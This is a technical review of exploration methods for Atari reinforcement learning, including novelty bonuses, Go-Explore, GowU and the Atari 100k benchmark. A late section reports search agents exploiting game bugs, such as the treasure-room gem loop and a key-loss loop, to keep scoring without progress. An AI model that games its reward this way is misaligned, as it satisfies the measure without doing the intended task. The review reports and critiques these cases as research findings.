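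When a game ends, the agent stops summing future score but continues summing future novelty bonuses into the next game. If the bonuses stopped too, the agent would treat death as the loss of all future novelty and become too cautious to explore dangerous places. The score has to stop because the agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. The agent therefore keeps separate value estimates for score and novelty, which also lets it use a discount factor of 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the bonus. Raising the score's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising the bonus's to 0.999 as well made it worse.

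The main runs used PPO with 128 parallel copies of the game, sticky actions and 1.97 billion frames, or just over a year of game time. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without the bonus and 4,753 for the human reference player. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally completed the first level. An agent trained on the bonus alone, with no access to the score, also explored widely and found 21 rooms in one run.

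With 1,024 copies and 16 billion frames, eight times as much play, the average rose by about a quarter to 10,070. Burda and colleagues also got quite different averages when they repeated one setting with new random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. They suspect that the outcome depends largely on early choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or right.

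### Never Give Up: novelty within a game and over a lifetime

RND's bonus fades as the predictor improves. Once a room is familiar, the bonus no longer rewards the agent for returning, even if the room leads somewhere new. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) added a second kind of novelty that resets at the start of each episode.

The agent first reduces each screen to a short list of numbers, called a controllable state. It learns this reduction by looking at two successive screens and working out which action came between them. Anything the agent doesn't affect is useless for this task, so the network tends to ignore it. During a game, the agent stores every controllable state in a memory, which it empties when the game ends. It compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory and receives an episodic bonus of

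1 ÷ (√ΣK + c)

The similarity K is 1 for an identical state and close to 0 for a distant one, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The bonus is about 10 for a state unlike anything in memory. It is about 1 if one of the ten neighbours is identical and the rest are far away, and about 1/3 if nine are identical.

The agent then multiplies this bonus by a lifetime factor based on RND's error. The factor lies between 1 and 5, so places that are new over the whole of training get a larger bonus. Because the factor can't fall below 1, it never removes the bonus, and the agent is still rewarded for revisiting a well-known room in each new game.

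A permanent bonus would also distract the agent from scoring. The network therefore learns 32 policies at once, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 is trained only to maximize the score, and the reported results come from it. The others explore, and all 32 share network weights.

Each run used 256 parallel copies of the game and 35 billion frames, or about 18 years of game time. Over three runs, the agent averaged 10,400 points on Montezuma's Revenge. R2D2, the same underlying agent without the novelty bonus, averaged 2,300 points with the same number of frames, so the extra frames alone would not have produced the higher score.

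R2D2 with RND's bonus alone also averaged 10,400, and Never Give Up without the lifetime factor scored only 3,000, so the older lifetime bonus seems to account for most of the score on this game. In Pitfall!, however, Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points, while R2D2 with RND scored about zero.

### Agent57 and MEME

Never Give Up divides play equally among its policies, however useful each one is. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) also uses 32 policies, each with its own β and its own discount, from 0.99 to 0.9999, but a simple selection rule called a bandit picks one at the start of each game. The bandit favours policies that scored well in recent games but sometimes tries others, so the agent can explore early in training and concentrate on scoring later.

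Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate the value of the score and the value of the novelty bonus. A small test showed the benefit in an empty room with a single coin, where taking the coin earns the only point and ends the episode. The best policy for score goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty avoids it. When one network represented both values, the scoring policy got worse as the weight on novelty increased. With two networks, it was much more robust to that increase.

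Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference score in all 57 games of the standard set. It did so in 51 games within 5 billion frames. Montezuma's Revenge and other hard-exploration games took longer, and Skiing took the longest, at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of game time. Skiing was slow because its penalties are delayed, which required a very high discount factor, so the total is a poor measure of how much data exploration needs. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value, but the agent's estimates become noisy and need more data.

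Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a redesigned Agent57 that passed the human reference in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of game time. The factor of 200 compares how many interactions each agent needed in its slowest game. Averaged over games, MEME needed 63 times fewer interactions than Agent57. In Alien, MEME averaged 41,049 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 averaged 3,094 after a billion. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists a score of 9,429 for MEME on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions.

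### The noisy-TV problem

An agent that earns a bonus for whatever it fails to predict can get stuck indefinitely watching a source of pure chance. The standard example is a television showing static. No amount of training makes the next image predictable, so the agent keeps collecting its bonus as long as it watches. Prediction error includes both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of experience and shrinks as the agent gains more, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and does not shrink.

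Burda and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with the same setup as RND, except that its bonus was the error in predicting the next screen from the current screen and action. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO with no bonus. By the end of training, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step at the doorway would carry the agent into the next room, so the bonus there stayed high.

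RND avoids this trap because the target network's output depends only on the current screen, so each screen has one correct prediction to learn. But RND remains vulnerable to images that keep changing. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in their work on Never Give Up, using a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. The RND agent learned not to walk into walls, then moved back and forth between two squares because each change of colour looked new. An agent rewarded for new controllable states ignored the colours and explored each branch before turning back.

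Controllable states can leave out information that matters. In Montezuma's Revenge, they captured Joe's position well but apparently contained too little information about how many keys he held. The network compares only two successive screens, so it may also miss effects that appear several steps after an action.

Later methods try directly to separate randomness from what the agent has yet to learn. Some train several prediction models and reward disagreement between them, since well-trained models should make similar predictions even about an event they can't predict exactly. Others estimate how noisy each outcome is and subtract that from the prediction error. BYOL-Explore rewards errors in predicting a learned summary of future screens. Its successor, BYOL-Hindsight (2023), adds a representation designed to filter out the randomness. Mhammedi and Cohan estimate from a graph that BYOL-Hindsight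 averages about 14,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, the highest average among the novelty-rewarded agents they compare.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Their method, learning progress monitoring, uses one network to predict the next screen and a second to predict how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is this expected old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. For random static, the two are about equal, so the bonus is close to zero. For a part of the game the agent is starting to understand, the log error might fall from 2.0 to 1.5, giving a bonus of 0.5. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing new.

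Learning progress monitoring was tested with deliberate noise. In Mountain Car, a simple driving task, the noise came from an added action that froze the car and showed a random observation. Learning progress monitoring covered 77 per cent of the possible states without the noise and 67 per cent with it. Coverage fell from 91 to 61 per cent for an ensemble of prediction models, and from 46 to 28 per cent for random network distillation (RND). In several Atari games, an idle action replaced the screen with a random photograph. In Space Invaders, this reduced the score of learning progress monitoring by 4 per cent, while the agent that had scored highest on the unmodified game lost all of its score.

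In Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress monitoring began to score within 20 million exploration steps, while RND needed 50 million. This suggests a faster start, but Hou and colleagues do not state how many runs they made or whether they used sticky actions, and they followed the agents for only a small part of the usual budget. The advantage over older work is also uncertain. If one step is four frames, 20 million steps is 80 million frames, and the pseudo-count agent of 2016 averaged 2,461 points at 50 million frames.

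### Why it takes so much play to follow a bonus

A game gives the same reward for the same event throughout training, but a novelty bonus changes as the agent learns, so the agent's value estimates keep going out of date. When the agent enters a new room, the bonus is high, and the agent begins to raise its value estimates for the actions that led there. Each return makes the room more familiar and the bonus smaller. The agent has to learn the route before the bonus fades, then find the next unfamiliar place and start again.

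Burda and colleagues tested whether an agent scores higher when its policy has more experience to learn from before the novelty bonus fades. They increased the number of parallel games from 32 to 1,024, which gave the policy more experience at each update, but limited the predictor's training data so that the bonus faded at about the same rate per update. Agents with more parallel games scored higher after a similar number of updates. They also used far more frames, so the experiment does not show that they were more sample-efficient.

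The agent also has to play from the first room each time to reach new areas. In one game, an RND agent passed through 17 rooms before it picked up a torch for the first time. If an agent gets through each room nine times out of ten, it survives 17 rooms on only one attempt in six, and it spends most of its play in places it already knows. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that training a policy merely to reach new states is inherently inefficient for reasons like this. Their method, GowU, restores saved game states instead.

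A fading bonus can also keep the agent from returning to promising areas, a problem known as detachment. Suppose two passages lead out of a room. The agent explores half of the left one and uses up most of the bonus there. It then happens to enter the right passage, where everything is new, and its policy shifts toward that passage. By the time the right passage is familiar, the second half of the left one is still unexplored, but the agent no longer gets a bonus for crossing the first half, and its policy no longer leads there.

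Never Give Up's episodic bonus is a partial remedy, because old rooms become worth visiting again in the next game. In a further experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues emptied the episodic memory only after every three games, so that the agent earned less for repeating a route from the previous game. They also gave it Joe's exact position, room, level and number of keys from the console's memory, which an ordinary agent doesn't have. The agent averaged 14,660 points in the first game of each set and 34,040 in the third, and used different combinations of keys and doors in the three games. The high score depended on the extra information, because the agent did not vary its choice of doors when it had to learn its own description of the screen.

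The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. The last two doors stand directly before the final room, so to finish the level the agent must save two keys for them and walk past easier doors worth 300 points each. Burda and colleagues found that RND's bonus was too small to make up for those lost points, so the agent rarely completed the level. In Never Give Up, the most exploratory policy averaged 16,800 points on this game, while the policy trained only to score averaged 10,400. The scoring policy had trouble learning to give up an early reward for a much later one.

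A novelty bonus can also attract the agent to situations that are rare in its experience only because most attempts at them end in death. Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a skull or moving between laser gates.

Researchers have tried to fix problems with RND's bonus. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) finds that the method is sensitive to the random network's initialisation and that the bonus disappears once the predictor has learned enough to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent and its decline easier to analyse. That analysis assumes the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for screens that look alike.

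### Comparing the budgets and scores

The table gives average scores on Montezuma's Revenge. The figures for MEME and BYOL-Hindsight come from Mhammedi and Cohan. A dash marks a detail missing from the score's source. The human reference score is 4,753.

| Agent | Frames (game time) | Runs | Sticky actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN variant with pseudo-counts, 2016 | 100 million (19 days) | 5 | yes | 3,439 |
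| PPO, no bonus, 2018 | 1.97 billion (1 year) | 3 to 10 | yes | 2,497 |
| PPO with RND, 2018 | 1.97 billion (1 year) | 3 to 10 | yes | 8,152 |
| PPO with RND, larger run, 2018 | 16 billion (8 years) | 3 to 10 | yes | 10,070 |
| R2D2, no bonus, 2020 | 35 billion (18 years) | 3 | apparently not | 2,300 |
| R2D2 with RND, 2020 | 35 billion (18 years) | 3 | apparently not | 10,400 |
| Never Give Up, 2020 | 35 billion (18 years) | 3 | apparently not | 10,400 |
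| Agent57, 2020 | over 5 billion for this game, 78 billion for all 57 | 6 | apparently not | above 4,753 |
| MEME, 2022 | 390 million for all 57 games (75 days); — for this score | — | yes | 9,429 |
| BYOL-Hindsight, 2023 | — | — | yes | about 14,500 |
| Learning progress monitoring, 2025 | about 80 million at first scores (15 days) | — | — | begins to score |

The clearest evidence comes from comparisons within a single study that use the same learner and the same number of frames. In one comparison, a lifetime novelty bonus raised the average score from 2,497 to 8,152, and in another it raised the average from 2,300 to 10,400. The two agents without a bonus scored about the same, although one had played 18 times as much, which suggests that more experience does little for an agent that is not rewarded for finding new places.

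Comparisons between studies are much weaker, because some used sticky actions and others apparently did not. The measures differ too, since Burda and colleagues report performance at the end of training, whereas the Never Give Up and Agent57 figures are the highest average reached at any point, which favours runs whose scores rise and then fall. With only three runs and a game in which one early turn can decide the outcome, a difference of a thousand points means little. The budgets also leave out tuning. The settings for Never Give Up came from a search on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, and the 35 billion frames exclude that search.

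A successful run shows only that one agent, with one set of settings, could reach its score in that many frames. A better agent might reach the same score in fewer. In 2020, 78 billion frames was the smallest number known to produce human-level scores in all 57 games. Two years later, MEME did so with 390 million, while still learning by trial and error from the score and a novelty bonus.

Failures in short runs are also poor evidence that long runs are necessary. Hou and colleagues wrote their own version of Never Give Up, because no official code was available, and it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million steps. The pseudo-count agent had averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames, which is a quarter of that experience at four frames per step.

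## Experiments that restore saved game states

An emulator can save the exact state of a game and restore it later. Researchers can use this to test how much of an agent's experience goes into getting back to places it has already reached. The agents trained with a novelty bonus had to play from the first room each time before they could explore anything new. An agent that restores a saved state skips that trip, so the drop in the number of frames it needs is an estimate of how many frames the trip took.

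### How much restoring can save in principle

In a game without randomness, restoring a saved state only spares the agent the steps needed to return to that state, because it could also get there by repeating the same button presses. In the chain of 20 choices with one reward at the end, an agent that remembers which actions led to the dead end and saves the game after each correct choice needs at most two tries per choice, or 40 steps. An agent with the same memory but no saved games has to start over after each mistake, so it needs up to 21 attempts of 20 steps each, or 420 steps. Random play needs about 21 million steps on average. Most of the reduction comes from remembering what the agent has already tried, and restoring saved states reduces the number of steps by a further factor of about ten.

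Restoring saved states can be far more valuable when outcomes are random. Suppose a route includes 20 button presses that must each take effect at exactly the right step. With sticky actions, a replayed recording gets all 20 right only 0.3 per cent of the time. Without saved games, the agent has to learn a policy that recovers from mistimed presses before it can explore from the end of the route. Mhammedi and Cohan cite several proofs, published since 2021, that agents able to restore states can learn efficiently in some classes of problems where agents limited to ordinary play can't. In one such class, the optimal action values are a weighted sum of known features of the state.

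Some games remain intractable even when the agent can restore saved states. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, so the agent still has to try the sequences one by one, and restoring only saves it from repeating the moves they share.

### Go-Explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) attributes the failures of novelty-rewarded agents to two problems, detachment and derailment. Detachment is the loss of a half-explored route. Derailment happens because the random moves that help an agent find new places can also knock it off a long route before it reaches the end. If one decision in a hundred is random, the agent gets through a route of 500 decisions without a random move less than 1 per cent of the time. Many random moves are harmless, but in Montezuma's Revenge some are fatal.

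Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached. To decide whether two screens show the same place, the 2019 version shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey and treats identical results as one cell. For each cell, the archive holds a saved game state, the sequence of actions that led there, the length of that sequence and the score so far. The search then repeats four steps:

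1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for cells that the search has visited less often.
2. Restore the saved game state.
3. Take 100 random actions, each with a 95 per cent chance of repeating the one before, so that Joe keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the search has reached an old cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

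In a later version, the search chooses a cell with probability proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of exploration rounds that have passed through the cell. It is five times as likely to start from a cell with three such rounds as from one with 99. The search doesn't use a neural network.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) added a way to choose the size and shading of the shrunken screens automatically for each game. On Montezuma's Revenge, 50 searches of 2 billion frames each found routes worth 24,758 points on average. Policies trained on such routes averaged 43,791 points with sticky actions, about four times Never Give Up's average. Each policy used the results of ten searches and then trained for 10 billion frames. The total of 30 billion frames, or about 16 years of game time, was slightly less than Never Give Up used.

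In the 2019 experiments, the game was deterministic during the search, so the program could have returned to each cell by replaying the stored actions. Restoring the saved state instead cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold, because with replay at least nine out of ten steps would have gone into returning to cells the program had already visited.

Ecoffet and colleagues compared restoring saved states with using a novelty bonus on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a specified shelf, and it earned a reward only for success. There were four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Go-Explore found a way to reach every shelf within 20 million frames. A PPO agent with a visit-count bonus based on the same cells found no reward in 2 billion frames. In 18 of the 20 PPO runs they examined, the agent touched the object at least ten times as often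 as it gripped it, although gripping usually earned a larger bonus. The agent had discovered how to grip the object but couldn't do it reliably, as one would expect if derailment was the problem.

Another version of Go-Explore returns to cells without restoring saved states, by learning a policy that follows a stored route from cell to cell. On Montezuma's Revenge, both this version and a restoring version used cells based on the character's position, room, level and keys, which hand-written detectors read from the screen. The version without restoring averaged 97,728 points after 12 billion frames, with sticky actions throughout. The restoring version averaged 1.7 million points, using about 20 billion frames per policy. These scores exaggerate the difference, because the levels after the third are nearly identical and an agent that gets that far can keep scoring until time runs out. Even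 without restoring states, the agent scored far more than the novelty-rewarded agents, although the detectors gave it help that those agents did not have.

Defining cells better saved about as much experience as restoring game states did. In the 2019 experiments, searches that used the detectors to define cells finished the first level after an average of 58 million frames. Searches that used shrunken screens took an average of 640 million frames, excluding the 43% of runs that never finished the level.

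### The backward algorithm

A search that restores saved game states produces a list of button presses, which can fail as soon as sticky actions change the timing. To train a policy that copes with such changes, Go-Explore uses the backward algorithm. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) introduced this algorithm to learn from a recording of one human game.

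Training begins near the end of the recording and works backward. For the first key, the program restores a moment when Joe is one jump away from it. Once the agent can make that jump, the program starts it halfway up the ladder, then at the point where it has to jump over the skull, then on the rope, and finally at the start of the game. At each stage the agent has to learn only a short new stretch, because it has already learned the part that follows. Salimans and Chen moved the starting point back whenever at least 20 per cent of the parallel games matched the recording's score from that point on. The agent doesn't have to copy the recorded moves as long as it scores as well.

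They first tested the idea on a chain of N choices like the one above. The number of steps ordinary learning needed grew exponentially with N. With a demonstration, the agent learned one choice at a time, taking roughly N steps for each, so the total grew only with N². For 20 choices, that is a few hundred steps, give or take a constant factor, instead of millions.

For Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen recorded a 15-minute game worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The trained agent scored 74,500 by picking up extra diamonds, but its average fell to 10,000 with sticky actions. Training took about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of game time. The agent never had to discover the route or play its way back to a starting point, so nearly all of this experience went into learning to follow a known route. A run took two weeks on 128 graphics processors,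 which made it impractical to check how much results vary between runs. The method also failed on Gravitar and Pitfall!.

More demonstrations make the backward algorithm more reliable. In the 2019 Go-Explore experiments, training succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts with one demonstration and in all five attempts with ten.

One demonstration can now be enough to learn shorter tasks. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) starts a simulated robot from earlier and earlier points in a demonstration, and then from new starting positions. With one demonstration per task and a reward only for success, the average success rate over 14 tasks came close to 100 per cent within an hour of training. The method worked almost as well when the demonstration contained states but no actions. It runs many simulations at once on a graphics processor, and aims to shorten training time rather than reduce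 the number of simulated steps.

### Go-With-Uncertainty

Mhammedi and Cohan's method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), replaces the archive with 128 games, called particles, that run side by side in four groups of 32. On Montezuma's Revenge, the program picks a random action for each particle and holds it for 5 to 15 steps, with a 20 per cent chance at each step of taking a random action instead. It stops early if the particle scores, so that it can save the game before anything goes wrong.

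After each round, the program picks the surviving particle with the highest score in each group. If several are tied, it chooses the one whose screen is least familiar, as measured by RND's prediction error. Suppose three particles survive. Two have 400 points, with prediction errors of 0.2 and 0.6, and the third has 100 points and a prediction error of 0.9. The program picks the particle with 400 points and an error of 0.6.

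The program then turns every dead particle in the group into a copy of the winner, while the other survivors carry on. After 10 to 20 rounds, every particle in the group becomes a copy of the current winner. A group whose best score has fallen behind moves to the best state that any group has found. If every particle in a group dies in the same round, each one returns to a state saved one to three rounds earlier and continues from there. GowU trains no policy during this search, so it avoids learning from a bonus that keeps changing.

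The idea of copying survivors comes from Go-With-The-Winners, a 1994 algorithm for finding the deepest point of a tree. Mhammedi and Cohan show why it works with an artificial example. A correct path has a series of forks, and at each fork one branch continues the path while the other leads into a trap. Inside a trap, two thirds of the moves at every step are dead ends. If a fraction x of the particles is on the correct path, half of them choose the right branch at the next fork. The other half enter a new trap but survive the step, while only a third of the particles already inside traps survive. Once copies of the survivors have replaced the dead, the fraction on the correct path is

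x′ = (x/2) ÷ (x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x / (2 + 4x)

The fraction of particles on the path starts at 1, falls to 1/2, 3/8 and 9/28, and never drops below 1/4. With 100 particles, about 25 or more are on the path at each fork, and they are very unlikely to all take the wrong branch. Getting through 20 forks therefore takes about 2,000 moves, whereas a single random walker would need about a million attempts. This speedup depends on traps that kill particles quickly. Mhammedi and Cohan note that for any fixed search strategy, some trees still require exponential time.

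In 100 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, each lasting 400 million frames with sticky actions, GowU's best routes averaged 98,249 points, with a standard deviation of 18,102. After 100 million frames, the average was 48,444. Go-Explore's searches averaged 24,758 after 2 billion frames, about a quarter of GowU's final average with five times as many frames.

GowU scores far above the human reference, but its sample efficiency is still low. Its 400 million frames equal about 77 days of continuous play, about 900 times as long as a two-hour practice session. That count also leaves out the frames a player without saved games would spend returning to earlier states.

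The table gives average scores for both methods. The Go-Explore figures are for the version without detectors, after searches of 2 billion frames. GowU's searches took 600 million frames on Pitfall! and Venture.

| Game | Human reference | Go-Explore: routes found | Go-Explore: trained policies | GowU: routes found | GowU: trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 24,758 | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
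| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 6,945 | 6,954 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 3,074 | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

The search that finds a route can undo mistakes by restoring saved states, so only the trained policies' scores are comparable with those of ordinary agents. GowU's policies improved most on Go-Explore's in Pitfall!, where the highest possible score is 112,000.

Mhammedi and Cohan also removed parts of GowU to see which ones mattered, running each variant eight times on Montezuma's Revenge. When the program picked the winner at random from the survivors, the search did not finish the first level, so it needs a good way to choose which states to restore. But the random choice seems to have ignored score as well as uncertainty, so the test may overstate the importance of uncertainty. Without the step that turns a whole group into copies of its winner, the search did only slightly better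 than it did with random winners. Two or four groups worked about equally well, eight groups did worse, and a single group did worst.

### The cost of turning a route into a policy

GowU trains its policies with a version of the backward algorithm, and this second phase takes much more play than the search. Each policy trained for 15 to 20 billion frames, or 8 to 11 years of game time, on ten routes from ten different searches. On Montezuma's Revenge, the ten searches took 4 billion frames in total, so a finished policy used 19 to 24 billion frames, or 10 to 13 years. The training budget was set in advance, so fewer frames might have been enough.

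Go-Explore used 20 billion frames to search and 10 billion to train. GowU used a fifth as many frames to search but more to train, so its total was only 20 to 37 per cent lower. Its policies scored more than four times as high as Go-Explore's.

The policies also scored about twice as much as the routes they learned from. The backward algorithm rewards a higher score rather than copying a route exactly. Instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys, some of the best policies moved back and forth next door until the key in the first room reappeared. Average scores ranged from 130,501 points in the worst of ten training runs to 263,111 in the best.

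Finding a solution also took far fewer frames than training a policy in tests with a simulated five-fingered hand. GowU took a median of 24,142 frames to find a way to drive in a nail and 224,338 to find a way to open a door. The policies had to do these tasks from camera images, with the nail or door in a different position each time. Training them took a median of 9.9 million frames for the nail and 27.6 million for the door, and they succeeded in 100 per cent of nail trials and 98 per cent of door trials. If an agent can restore states, finding a successful route may therefore take far less experience than learning to succeed reliably when conditions change.

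### Determinism, failure signals and reward loops

Go-Explore restored saved states while searching deterministic games, and used sticky actions only in training and testing. Researchers disagreed about whether this was a fair test of exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that most agents will train in simulators, and that only the final policy needs to handle randomness.

They also describe a case in which the approach would fail. A robot has to cross a busy highway, and there is a safe bridge some distance away. A search with saved states can move the robot between the cars, saving after each lucky step, until it finds a route that is shorter than the one over the bridge but that no policy can follow reliably. GowU's searches included sticky actions, but they could also keep lucky outcomes and discard unlucky ones, so some of its routes may have the same weakness. The high scores of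 the trained policies show that this was not a serious obstacle in the three Atari games.

GowU also relies on failure signals that Mhammedi and Cohan chose by hand. A particle counts as dead when it loses a life or, in Pitfall!, any points. In the simulated-hand tasks, first touching the right object earns an extra reward, and a particle that then loses contact counts as dead. The ablations do not show how much these signals helped.

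Pitfall! normally ends after 20 minutes. During the search, the program kept resetting the game's clock by writing to the console's memory, so the routes worth 54,440 points may have taken longer than 20 minutes. The clock ran normally during training and testing, and the trained policies scored 101,972 points within the time limit.

Both methods found ways to keep scoring without making progress. In the 2019 experiments, Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that keeps Joe in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Of the 57 searches that finished the first level, 51 used this bug in their highest-scoring route. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded such routes before training.

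GowU found another bug, which Mhammedi and Cohan say nobody had documented before. In the middle room of each level, Joe can jump left from a rope toward a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. If he is carrying a key when he hits the platform, he loses the key and collects a reward. He can wait for the key in the first room to reappear, fetch it and repeat this without leaving the level. Because GowU ranks particles by score first, this loop could trap all of them.

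To block this trick, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that runs whenever a particle scores. It compares a patch of 20 by 20 pixels with stored images of the middle room and checks for sudden movement near the rope. If both checks are positive, the particle counts as dead. They describe their Atari results as not relying on domain-specific knowledge, but the detector targets one trick in one game, and they could write it only after seeing that the search had found the trick.

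## The Atari 100k protocol and what its scores mean

GowU restored saved games and still used about 77 days of play per search. The Atari 100k benchmark instead limits agents to about two hours of play per game, and researchers compare how well they play afterward. The score depends on which games are in the set, how the researchers ran the test and how they averaged the results, and researchers have disagreed about all three.

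### Two hours of play

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues set the Atari 100k budget in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) to test SimPLe, an agent that trains inside a learned video predictor of the game. SimPLe took 6,400 random steps in the real game, then another 6,400 steps there in each of 15 training rounds. The total was 102,400 steps, or 114 minutes of play, which is rounded to 100,000 steps in the benchmark's name.

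Only training steps in the real game count toward the budget. SimPLe took another 15.2 million steps inside its own predictor, about 150 times the real budget. After training, the agent plays test games, which don't count either, and its average score across them is its score for that run.

Researchers repeat the whole procedure several times with different random seeds. Kaiser and colleagues made five runs per game and found that the best was often much better than the average. The number of runs stays small partly because each takes so long. Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), who also made five in *JEDI*, report that one run of DIAMOND, a recent agent, takes 98 hours on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, five runs on each of 26 games would take 12,740 hours. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023), in *Atari-5*, estimate 13,680 processor hours for a single long training run of Rainbow,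 a widely used descendant of DQN, on each of 57 games. The processors differ, but a test with very little play can evidently need about as much computation as one with 500 times more play.

### Games that agents could already learn

The benchmark has 26 games. Kaiser and colleagues chose them because existing model-free agents, which learn without predicting the game, could solve them. Specifically, they kept only the games in which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play after 100,000 steps.

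Atari 100k consists of games in which two hours of play was already known to be enough to learn something. It therefore excludes Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Venture, Gravitar and Solaris, five of the seven games on the usual hard-exploration list, and progress on it is weak evidence of progress at finding very rare rewards. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, calls this way of choosing games a selection bias, since games that suited SimPLe or Rainbow were more likely to be included than games that suited some other method.

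The two remaining hard-exploration games are Freeway and Private Eye. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent in Freeway earns nothing until the chicken has completed a crossing. Private Eye has a small reward in its opening scene, after which the agent must search many other scenes. Several agents collect only the small reward and finish with 100 points, a normalised score of 0.001, compared with 69,571 points for the human reference player.

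Results in Freeway tend to be all or nothing. Lu and colleagues retrained several published agents once each. TWISTER made no crossings in 20 test games, compared with a published average of 32, and STORM averaged 0.2, compared with a published 34. These results suggest that a run's score depends heavily on whether it happens to stumble on a first crossing, though one rerun can't show that a published average is wrong. The human reference is 29.6 crossings, so the difference between 0 and 32 in Freeway changes an agent's mean over all 26 games by 0.04.

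Aitchison and colleagues chose games more systematically. They collected the published scores of 62 algorithms and searched for the five games that best predict an algorithm's median score over the usual 57. This set, Atari-5, contains Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. A formula based on the logarithms of the five scores usually comes within about 10 per cent of the true median. In a test on four algorithms from a paper outside the original data, the estimates were 13 to 26 per cent too low, but the ranking was correct except for one swapped pair.

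Atari-5 does not fill the gap left by Atari 100k, because it predicts results in the hard-exploration games poorly. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those games separately. An Atari-5 score also can't be calculated from Atari 100k results, because only Battle Zone and Q*bert are in both sets.

### Settings that differ between papers

Two papers can both report Atari 100k scores and still have run somewhat different tests. The table lists the main differences.

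| Setting | How it varies | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Usually off | Without them, an agent can profit from memorised timing. Kaiser and colleagues also trained SimPLe with them and got similar results in most games. |
| Lost lives | In training, a lost life may or may not count as the end of the game | The signal tells the agent that dying is costly before the score does, but it can also make the agent too cautious. |
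| Images | 105 × 80 pixels in colour for SimPLe, 64 × 64 in colour for JEDI, 84 × 84 in grey for DQN | Shrinking the screen can blur small objects such as the ball in Pong, and grey images lose differences in colour. |
| Start of test games | Always identical, or after up to 30 idle steps | If the game and the policy are both deterministic, identical starts produce the same game every time. |
| Time limit | Usually 108,000 frames (30 minutes), but 400,000 for Go-Explore | A longer limit raises the highest possible score and rewards staying alive over scoring quickly. |
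| Tuning | One group of settings for all games, or the best of several for each game | Choosing after the fact turns some luck into apparent skill. |

How lost lives were handled greatly affected A3C in the pseudo-count experiments. But those were long runs with a novelty bonus, and the effect could be quite different after two hours of play.

Tuning for each game has a smaller effect. Lim and colleagues trained JEDI with two batch sizes (the number of examples in each update) and reported the better result for each game. If the two sizes are equally good and chance moves each average up or down by about 0.1, the better result will exceed the true level by about 0.06 on average. They disclose the choice, but a rival agent trained with a single batch size gets no such boost.

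Reported margins of error can also mean different things. Lu and colleagues report the spread of one trained agent's scores over 20 test games. This measures how consistently that agent plays, but not how much the result would change if they trained it again.

### The human tester and the world record

The human reference player was a professional games tester. According to DeepMind's 2015 paper in *Nature*, the tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 test games of up to five minutes each, with the sound off. The practice time is close to an agent's budget on Atari 100k, but the comparison is not equal because the tester started with prior knowledge.

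Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argue in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that the tester's scores underestimate what people can do. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) replaces the human score in the normalisation formula with the world record for each of 57 games. In Chopper Command, the tester scored 7,388 points, but the score can go up to 999,900, a normalised score of 152. In Pong, a perfect game has a normalised score of only 1.18. An agent described as superhuman might therefore be close to the best possible play in one game and far from it in another.

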